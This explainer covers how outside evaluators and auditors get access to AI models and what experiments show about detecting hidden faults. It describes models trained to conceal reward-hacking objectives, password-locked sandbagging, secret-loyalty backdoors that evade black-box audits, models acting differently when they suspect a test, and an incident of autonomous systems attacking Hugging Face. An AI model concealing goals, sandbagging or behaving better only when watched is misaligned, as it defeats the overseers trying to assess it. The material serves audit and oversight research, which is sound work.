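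There is little evidence about how well specialists use AI documents. The experiments included almost no regulators or auditors and mostly used online volunteers and tasks lasting minutes. An auditor might spend weeks on a system, request its logs and rerun cases, so the poor results for ordinary readers may not apply to auditors. The closest match is the compliance experts who wrote better emails from a short card. But the technology workers who missed the aquarium error were all familiar with agents. Bogucka and colleagues also cite research finding that the technical details in such documents did not match the decisions regulators and civil society groups had to make.

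How cases reach the specialist matters a lot, because an ombudsman who waits for complaints depends on ordinary people to notice that something is wrong. In the credit experiment, about half of the participants accepted the refusal that ignored relevant facts even with the most effective explanation, and 69% accepted it when they could see the exact rule. Those cases would never have reached the ombudsman. A regulator that checks a random sample of refusals could find a faulty rule even if no claimant had complained.

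## How outside researchers and evaluators get access

Most outside researchers and evaluators can examine only what a company agrees to show them. A regulator, by contrast, can demand the files behind any insurance refusals it samples. Developers have long offered several limited forms of access, and in the autumn of 2026 two of the largest began letting evaluators work inside their offices.

In a 2023 study, Bucknall and Trager examined what access these researchers need. They counted which kinds of access published safety research had relied on and interviewed AI researchers about what mattered most to their own work. They found that needs varied greatly between fields and recommended "research APIs", interfaces that would give researchers more access than ordinary customers get. Researchers could see the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words, control how it chooses among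 them, and fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new examples. Old versions would also stay available after the developer replaced them, because nobody could otherwise rerun the refused insurance claim on the version that decided it.

### Testing from outside

The public interface is the easiest route, because a researcher needs only an ordinary customer's account. Charnock and colleagues point out that a released product's safeguards can hide what the model can do, and that usage limits may prevent researchers from running enough tests for statistically sound results. Researchers also can find dangers only after the public has the product. The insurer's claims agent isn't open to the public, so a researcher could only build an imitation of it on the same language model and guess at the instructions.

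Some developers run programmes for outside researchers, who apply with a proposal. The developer decides which projects to support and typically gives those researchers free credits, and occasionally a feature that customers lack. This lowers the cost of the research, but the researchers usually still use the same interface as customers.

Evaluators get closer access when a developer invites them to test a model before release. The two sides agree terms, the developer provides a version of the model, and the evaluator tests it and reports back. OpenAI wrote in its reply to a Future of Life Institute survey (2025) that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of its o3 model (copies saved before it was finished) as well as the final candidates for launch. A developer can also switch off its filters or supply a "helpful-only" version that doesn't refuse requests. According to Charnock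 and colleagues, this gives evaluators a better idea of the most a model could do. If evaluators can also read the chain of thought, they can more easily tell whether a model is unable to do something or unwilling to do it.

Outside evaluators often have little time. Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly pursue their own aims, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

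Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the last checkpoint before release comes too late. A model may do serious harm while the company's own staff are using it, long before public release. Apollo's example is the incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development than the last checkpoint. Much also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a test of the model doesn't cover, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo had something to gain from this argument, since it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published the paper, but its point about timing is still a good one.

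Judging by METR's record, this kind of testing seems to depend largely on invitations. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 METR reports on particular models since 2023. Twelve were partnerships, all covering models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three had no company involvement and covered models from DeepSeek and Alibaba (the Qwen family), Chinese developers that let anyone download many of their models. No report on the list covers a closed model whose developer wasn't involved.

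### Seeing inside the model

With structured access, a researcher picks a permitted operation, such as reading the activations at one layer or fine-tuning on a set of examples, and the developer's servers run it and return the result. But even a short list of operations can expose the developer's secrets. Charnock and colleagues cite work showing that the probabilities a model returns can reveal details of its size and architecture.

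A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer that can protect both developer and evaluator by running a program without letting either see what the other put in. The developer loads the model, the evaluator loads the test, and the enclave releases only what both have agreed may come out. An evaluator could use it to keep test questions secret so that the developer couldn't train on them. A related tool, the zero-knowledge proof, lets a company prove a fact about a model or dataset without revealing either. Charnock and colleagues think these privacy-preserving tools could allow much deeper access, but note that they need to handle large computations more efficiently and that enclaves still require everyone to be online at once.

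Evaluators who use an enclave also get answers only to questions they planned in advance. They could confirm that the claims agent refuses whenever the risk score is high, without seeing the scoring formula. The enclave would help them much less if they didn't already suspect that the score mattered.

Researchers don't need permission to study a model with open weights. They can download the files, run them on suitable hardware, and read or change any activation. The downloaded files don't change, so another team can repeat the experiment years later. But the download contains nothing about the products companies have built on the model. Someone investigating the refused claim would still need the insurer's instructions to the agent and the policy text the agent retrieved.

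### Testing by governments

Government institutes have mostly relied on voluntary agreements too. OpenAI was one of the first companies to sign them with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Typically, the company supplies a model before release, and government specialists test it for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that the UK institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and that the US centre's mandate changed in 2025 to focus on national security, including possible backdoors in adversaries' AI systems.

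Companies can withdraw from a voluntary arrangement. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the UK institute would not get to test either company's new models. Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The institute's December report, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, covers a test of a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, so the refusal wasn't final.

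Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model whether or not its developer is willing, either when the developer's documents aren't enough to check compliance or to investigate systemic risks. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including access to source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. An outside researcher could gain access as one of those experts but has no right to demand it alone. In the insurance case, the Commission could examine the language model this way, but not the insurer's use of it.

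### What counts as "appropriate" access

Developers that follow the safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice promise outside evaluators "appropriate" access to a model, information about it and time to test it. Under the Code, "appropriate" may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes, but evaluators can't tell from these phrases what to expect. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels to match these phrases.

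| Level | Access to the model | Information | The Code's phrase | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Best practice | Minor updates, or new models with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | The state of the art | Releases with a significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More innovative | Step-changes in capabilities, or when the decision to release depends on the results |

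The information given to evaluators can include details of the training data, the safeguards and the model's configuration, as well as the company's own test results. It helps evaluators find blind spots and check the company's claims, but competitors or attackers could also use it. The third dimension of the scheme is time, which ranges from no access before release to more than 20 working days. Longer access lets evaluators design tests for the particular model, fix faults in those tests and rerun them, but the company has to spend more staff time on the evaluation and may have to delay its launch.

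Charnock and colleagues based the levels partly on what companies already do, which makes them realistic but undemanding. Under their reading, a developer could meet the Code's "best practice" standard while showing evaluators only a model's outputs. They present the levels as descriptive and expect the standards to change. The levels are also meant for evaluations of dangerous capabilities, so even AL3 would not normally give an evaluator access to an insurer's log of one claim.

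Brundage and colleagues use four AI Assurance Levels to grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. At higher levels, they take less for granted and examine the whole organisation. At the top level, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The researchers describe level 1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it for frontier AI in general, with level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible.

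They also want auditors to state the assumptions behind their findings, and the findings to lapse when those assumptions stop being true. That would be useful for a product like the claims agent, because a clean audit from January would no longer apply if the insurer rewrote the agent's instructions in February.

### What companies risk by letting people in

Developers often cite security as their reason for restricting access. Hurel and colleagues, writing for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, tried to break this concern into parts. They consulted 39 experts, mainly through three workshops between October and December 2025. The participants included evaluators, cybersecurity specialists and staff from AI companies.

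Hurel and colleagues use a matrix to rate the severity of seven security risks for each of six types of access. The types of access range from sending queries to seeing model internals, training data, evaluation data and computing infrastructure. The risks are theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, tampering with it, getting round its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen login details, and access that continues after it should have ended. They then suggest technical, procedural and contractual safeguards, and assign each to the developer, the evaluator or both.

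The ratings are expert judgments, not counts of actual leaks, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Google, which has to make these decisions about its own models, supported the project, though the paper says its views are not necessarily Google's. The matrix is most useful as an argument against treating access as all or nothing. Reading a company's safety documents on site doesn't let an evaluator copy the model's weights, so fear of weight theft is no reason to withhold the documents.

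A leak to a rival is harder to prevent. Someone who evaluates several companies may carry know-how from one to another without meaning to. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies borrow safeguards from other industries, such as separating duties so that no single evaluator sees everything, issuing accounts that expire automatically, logging which files people open, and providing supervised reading rooms. Brundage and colleagues add that a few members of an audit team could see the most sensitive material under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system could summarise it for them.

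Some evaluators already limit who on their own staff can see confidential information. METR (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality for its own information. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. These measures take time on both sides, and Charnock and colleagues warn that a developer may not have enough experienced staff to carry them out. They suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and adopting standard terms to shorten negotiations.

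### Embedded evaluation in autumn 2026

An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer's premises or systems. The idea moved quickly from proposal to practice after details of the Hugging Face attack came out. Anthropic promised to bring in evaluators with employee-level access, and on 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge. Later that month, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator.

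On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They set out five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent and keep full editorial control. AI companies don't own or govern them, have no other significant business with them, and don't make payment depend on the findings.
2. Companies embed several organisations with different expertise and let them report where they disagree.
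3. Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company gets a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect critical intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety.
4. Companies don't retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and funding continues even then.
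5. Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees who assess similar risks, including private conversations with relevant staff.

The signatories, who include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed in a personal capacity. Some work for METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which do this kind of evaluation and would benefit from better terms. The fifth condition exempts sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. The exemption is reasonable, but it means that even an ideal evaluator embedded at the language model's developer might never see the insurer's records of the water-damage claim.

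The letter cites the Forum's AEF-1 standard as an example of how to make such conditions routine. AEF-1 sets "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations, including "sufficient technical access" to assess whatever the evaluator is studying. Evaluators have begun to adopt it. "Sufficient" leaves much open to negotiation, but evaluators can use the standard as a checklist to report which conditions a company met.

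#### The dispute over publication

Publication was the most contested of these conditions. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. On 13 October Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over publication, according to two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices could take trade secrets to rivals. The parties discussed having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

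*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to anonymous sources, Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and approve reports by new ones while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes confidential details, and that evaluators can disclose when it has made large cuts.

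The Forum's answer to the fear of leaks is time-limited redaction. A deadline stops a company from delaying a report indefinitely, but it doesn't settle what counts as a trade secret. Another of Reuters' sources said the information companies most want to protect can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk, and a deadline doesn't resolve that conflict. Having employees watch evaluators could also make other staff less frank with them.

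METR's next report on Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, state whether its findings depended on redacted material, and list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Amodei's promise therefore held for the main conclusions but not for most of the best evidence behind them.

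#### What evaluators actually got

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks and could use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture and talking to others, including Hugging Face.

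A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations. The details in the table come from the evaluators' announcements and from Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes OpenAI's terms at length.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | What it examines | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice | Needs OpenAI's confirmation, or its own proof, to publish what staff say |
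| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the monitoring of models | First phase covers a single training run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

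Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms of this route. OpenAI first vets the evaluators for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Starting in early December, they work on site for six weeks with devices that OpenAI supplies. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read raw chains of thought, selected internal tests and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for anything else.

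Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the board of OpenAI's parent foundation. OpenAI receives the report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, a broader category than the Forum's letter allows. Transluce has editorial control over the rest of the report, and the board committee receives the unredacted version. Transluce says its access is not "employee-level" or "employee-like".

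Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the scopes in OpenAI's programme were very narrow and that only two of the four evaluators seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

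OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and request official statements about things they learned informally. Mowshowitz thinks the evaluators are good choices and is glad the pilots are happening, but argues that the pilots fall short of Altman's pledge.

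Restrictions on talking to staff make decisions much harder to trace. A log may show which training run changed a model's behaviour, but often only the people involved remember why they chose it or which objections they overruled. Under the agreement described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo can publish what OpenAI staff say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal. The paper calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement.

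### Who chooses the evaluators and who pays them

So far the companies have picked their own evaluators. Anthropic pays Accenture, although it acknowledged when it announced the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Anthropic's criteria for independence exclude evaluators who hold shares in the company. The Forum's letter also rules out other significant business between an evaluator and the company it evaluates, which may be hard for any large consultancy to satisfy.

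METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, and Transluce is taking none for its pilot, but both use computing resources that developers supply and need developers to invite them back. METR is unusually frank about how this affects its work in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. For the report, it offered companies a "silent exit option", objected to redactions only when it had a fairly strong reason, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, and its candour is reassuring, but its account also indicates that companies can influence evaluators they don't pay.

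Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. He thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work.

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that standard contracts make it harder for companies to shop around for a friendly auditor. People would have to wait before moving between audit roles and industry jobs. A new body would oversee the auditors, much as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board oversees those of American listed companies. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits.

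Independence from AI companies won't satisfy everybody. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) notes that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing interest in AI risk. Having several evaluators with different backgrounds, as the Forum recommends, would also help address this objection.

### Protection for researchers without an invitation

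Researchers who test a product on their own initiative may break its terms of use, and the company could close their accounts or take legal action. Some companies promise not to do either if researchers meet certain conditions. OpenAI, for example, offered "Safe Harbor" to people who followed the rules of its bug bounty programme, which rewards reports of security flaws. Such a promise protects only the research the company chooses to include.

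The EU's Code goes somewhat further. Its signatories commit not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for their tests or publications, as long as the evaluators respect limits such as not deliberately disrupting the service. Brundage and colleagues want both governments and developers to create targeted safe harbours for good-faith research and auditing. These would protect only people who follow established best practices, and would be designed carefully so that no one escapes responsibility for real harm. Without similar protection for research on companies that use AI, a researcher who tested an insurer's agent by sending it dozens of invented claims could be accused of fraud.

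### From access to evidence

Companies have committed to letting evaluators in, and the remaining question is how to make the results useful. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is a fair warning about all these programmes, because an evaluator can be on site with the right permissions and still learn little. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the state of the science and the field's independence. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, similarly argues that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

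Even good access can produce ambiguous results. METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to put it together. Outsiders who haven't seen this evidence can't offer a better interpretation. The work is also hard to repeat if it requires an unreleased model, a company laptop and permission from the company under study.

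A report that finds no problem is particularly hard to interpret, because the evaluators may have looked in the wrong place or lacked the access they needed. Transluce has promised to publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. If it does, readers of a favourable report can tell which of OpenAI's tests Transluce examined.

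## Experiments on how much access auditors need

When companies and evaluators argue about access, they mostly assume that an auditor who sees more will find more. Researchers have begun to test this by planting faults in models and giving auditors different tools for finding them. Deeper access clearly helped with some tasks, but with others, more data or better questions helped as much, and a few tools made the auditors perform worse.

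### The argument for looking inside

In 2024, Casper and colleagues made the best-known case against purely black-box audits. A black-box auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs and has to guess which ones matter, so they can easily miss a failure that only an unusual input triggers.

With white-box access, auditors can use gradients, which measure how much a small change to each input or internal value would change the output. Auditors can then rely much less on luck to find inputs that break the model. They can also fine-tune the model to see whether a harmful ability that safety training suppressed comes back. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may tell users whatever suits their politics. A black-box auditor can only collect conversations and look for pandering. A white-box auditor can check whether the model's activations distinguish conservative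 users from liberal ones. If they don't, that is stronger evidence that the model will treat both groups alike.

The paper surveys techniques, so it shows what each kind of access makes possible but doesn't measure how much better the resulting audits are. Some of its evidence also weakens the case that auditors need white-box access to the model they are testing. Several of the most effective attacks on closed models such as GPT-4 came from researchers who developed the attack on an open model and then tried it on the closed one, so they needed white-box access only to the open model.

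Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing group AVERI, bases a newer argument on the risk that models behave better when they recognise a test. In a project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the chain of thought of OpenAI's o3 model. Removing the passages in which o3 speculated that it was in a test raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, while inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. A model may also suspect a test without writing that it does. Anthropic found signs of unstated suspicion in the activations of its Claude Mythos Preview model at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated suspicion.

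Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to have at least the raw chain of thought, intermediate activations, permission to fine-tune, and versions of the model with fewer safeguards. If a company's staff can suppress a model's awareness of being tested, Apollo wants outsiders to have an equivalent tool. The o3 result is good evidence that a black-box test can make a model look safer than it is. It's weaker evidence for white-box access, because the experiment required control over the model's written reasoning, not its activations.

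### Auditing games with human teams

In an auditing game, one team plants a fault in a model and another tries to find it without being told what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the most cited one for *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They gave a language model the hidden objective of reward hacking, or earning a high score in training by exploiting flaws in how the score is calculated. They used documents describing this behaviour to help plant the objective, then trained the model to conceal it.

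*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Access seems to explain why one team failed. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the team limited to an API did not.

This gives some support to Casper and colleagues, but it doesn't isolate the value of seeing inside the model. Training data is outside-the-box access, and a team that has it might find a planted objective by reading the documents, without examining the model's activations. Because the game had only one API team, we also can't separate the effect of that team's access from the effect of its skill. One technique from the game needs no access to the model's internals. It makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own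 reply, and that message may contain information the model has learned to leave out when it responds as the assistant.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, describes a successor game that widened the auditors' access in stages. A model sandbags when it conceals how capable it is. The "red team" prepared five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. The auditors, called the "blue team", had to identify the two sandbagging models.

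In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes, which are small detectors that researchers train on a model's activations. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly accusing all three honest models. The probes did better than the black-box methods, but the distracting habits caused false positives. In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 hours and could also train the models. It found the sandbagger it had missed but still classified only two of the five models correctly, which is worse than random guessing would do on average.

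Training was nevertheless the most useful kind of access in the game. A single worked example of a test question was enough to restore a sandbagger's full performance. Some honest models also improved after training, so a jump in scores didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging, whether or not they can detect it. They also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for reasons of their own. The same team studied the same five models twice, so some of its improvement may have come from the extra hours.

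*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) adds to the case for giving auditors fine-tuning access. In controlled settings, fine-tuning on a small, fixed set of examples brought out hidden behaviours even when the auditor didn't know what triggered them and the examples didn't closely resemble those behaviours. Nobody has yet properly compared the method with other ways of auditing. Fine-tuning is one of the easier kinds of access for a company to offer because it doesn't require sharing the model's weights. OpenAI, for example, let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 through an API.

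### Games that machines can replay

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent and prepared 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests or flattery of every user. They trained every model not to confess. The agent, running on Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 model, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right, which is a generous standard.

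With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best additions were all black-box techniques:

- having the model continue a piece of raw text (58.0%)
- having it write the user's next message (53.2%)
- starting its reply for it and letting it carry on (51.6%)

In each case, a second AI model wrote many varied prompts for the agent to use. Without the second model, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, so the improvement came largely from the wider range of prompts.

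The white-box tools were much less consistent. On the easiest models they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%, but on the models trained most strongly against confessing, the agent scored nearly four points lower with them than with chat alone. One tool changed the model's activations to make it more honest. It cut overall success to 22.3%, because the altered models confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent wasted time on them.

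Activations sometimes provided the decisive clue. One set of models was sceptical about AI regulation whenever a user mentioned specific legislation. Using chat alone, the agent found this behaviour in one of the models in only one of 16 runs. It succeeded in eight runs with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can label, because features about AI governance led it to the topic. But two of the black-box techniques each found it in 15 runs.

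These results count against the simple view that white-box tools find more, though the agent's limitations may partly explain them. It often had useful evidence but failed to form the right hypothesis, and a more capable auditor might do better with the same tools. The "black-box" access here was also broader than what an ordinary chat window gives, which doesn't let users submit unformatted text or write the beginning of the model's reply. A company could therefore offer black-box access and still rule out the three best techniques.

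Black-box methods can also fail completely. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models trained to favour a particular party under a certain condition. Five black-box techniques detected nothing when auditors didn't know whom the model favoured, even if they knew the condition. An automated auditing tool also couldn't reliably tell the loyal models from ordinary ones. A clean black-box audit is therefore weak evidence that a model has no narrow, deliberate backdoor, though these results don't prove that examining activations would have revealed the loyalty.

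### When the model explains itself falsely

Asking a model why it made a decision takes the least effort of any black-box method. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested when white-box tools improve on it. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten facts, using a hidden rule that depended on one to four of them. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned no explanation, and some learned to cite a false rule based on entirely different facts. An AI auditor saw ten decisions, sometimes with the output of one extra tool, and had to predict others. The table gives the percentage it predicted correctly.

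| What the auditor had | Truthful explanations | No trained explanation | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Plus the model's explanation | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Plus the best gradient tool | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Plus sparse autoencoder features | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |

When the model's answers were truthful, questioning it worked slightly better than any white-box tool. When they weren't, the best gradient tool added about four points and the other white-box methods added almost nothing. Zhong and colleagues found that gradients tracked which facts affected the decision, while most of the other tools mainly detected which facts were present.

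This set-up is fairly close to the insurance case, in which an agent may refuse because of the risk score but cite a policy clause. An auditor who hears a confident explanation doesn't know which column of the table applies. The gradient tool is useful mainly because it works about equally well in all three. But a four-point gain is modest, and the models had only two billion parameters and very tidy rules. Every method failed on the hardest rules, with accuracy of around 57–61%.

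### Behaviour that nobody planted

Games with planted faults may also make activation-reading tools look better than they are. Narrow training tends to leave unusual content in a model's activations, so an auditor can look for concepts that don't appear in the prompt. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Would this change your answer?* that this doesn't work when an ordinary feature of the prompt causes the behaviour.

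They collected unexpected behaviours that models showed without any such training. In 26 of 30 attempts, for example, Google's Gemma model misdescribed the range of numbers that a short piece of code would produce. The names of two values in the code, "max" and "min", had misled it. When the researchers changed them to "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30 attempts. An AI agent carried out each investigation of this kind by editing prompts and resampling the answers, and each investigation cost about $1–2.

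Karvonen and colleagues then asked another AI model to predict which edits would change a behaviour. Some predictors saw only the transcript, while others could also use one of three tools that read activations. None of the tools improved the predictions. The tools usually picked up both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the link between them.

Predictors could read activations but not alter them, so the result doesn't count against methods that intervene inside a model. The test also covers only behaviours that someone can explain by editing the prompt, for which black-box access is enough. Karvonen and colleagues argue that the failure is still a bad sign for harder cases, such as a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested, where nothing else can confirm a tool's output. Such output includes figures like the 6.5% that Apollo cites.

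### Measuring access against data and compute

In most of these experiments the auditor either had a tool or didn't. Goyal, Cen and Ho, at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, asked how valuable access is compared with two other resources an auditor might lack, data (the number of queries or transcripts) and compute (the size of the auditor's own analysis).

Goyal and colleagues use a small neural network, called a probe, as their auditor. They give it the information a real auditor would have at a given level of access, along with the correct answers for some cases, and then test it on new cases. At the lowest level, the probe gets only the model's output. Next it gets numerical scores, such as the probability of each word, and then the activations of the model's hidden layers, which are its successive stages of computation, starting with the layer nearest the output. The researchers ran every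 combination of access, data and compute 64 times.

A contour plot of the results has lines joining the combinations of resources that gave the same audit quality. A sloping line means an auditor can make up for having less of one resource by using more of another. If a line runs parallel to the access axis, for example, more access does not improve audit quality.

#### Fairness

The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

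gap = | average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B |

The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries to each. Full access to the hidden layers reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. More queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10 when the number of queries was fixed.

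This makes sense because the gap is defined by the model's outputs, and an auditor mainly needs enough of them to calculate a reliable average. A regulator who suspects that the insurer's agent refuses more claims from one neighbourhood should therefore ask for a large sample of claims before asking for activations.

#### Substituted answers

The second task was to catch a developer who cheats by reporting the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor submitted. The researchers made the swap hard to notice by choosing a substitute as close as possible to the real input but with the opposite prediction. An insurer could cheat in a similar way by running a slightly different claim when an auditor asks it to rerun the disputed one.

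With only the yes-or-no output, the probe scored about 0.50 on AUROC, a measure of how well a detector separates two classes, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. More data or compute didn't help, because either answer is plausible unless the auditor already knows how the model behaves. On average, the model's numerical score added 0.08 to the AUROC and the last hidden layer added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first hidden layer, which is closest to the input, added another 0.05, probably because it still carried information about the input that later layers had discarded. When the probe had access to more than the yes-or-no output, more data helped up to about 100 queries per model.

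The case for access is strong here, although the simulated developer made its deception easier to detect. It swapped the input but handed over the real activations that the swapped input produced. Goyal and colleagues note that faking consistent activations across several layers would be harder than flipping an answer, and that catching a developer who tried would take a more sophisticated probe and many samples.

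#### Lies, and what one layer is worth

The third task used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Each model was told either to answer honestly or to deceive, and then judged whether simple statements were true. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to something it normally got right. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction. The table gives the largest probe's average AUROC across the four models.

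| What the auditor sees | 100 transcripts | 1,000 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and reply | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Plus a summary of word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Plus one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Plus five more hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

An auditor who gets 3,000 transcripts and word probabilities from a company, but no activations, can expect a score of about 0.90. This means that, given one lie and one honest reply at random, the detector rates the lie as more suspicious nine times in ten. If the company shares activations from the hidden layer nearest the output, the auditor scores slightly higher on average, 0.92, with only 100 transcripts. With both that layer and the 3,000 transcripts, the score rises to 0.98, and access to the five deeper layers adds only about 0.01.

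An auditor with word probabilities and 1,000 transcripts does about as well as one with only the text of 3,000 transcripts. A company that refuses to show any hidden layers could therefore still reduce the data an auditor needs by about two-thirds if it shared word probabilities. Compute is a poor substitute for access or data, since making the probe 25 times larger with 3,000 transcripts never raised its score by more than 0.035.

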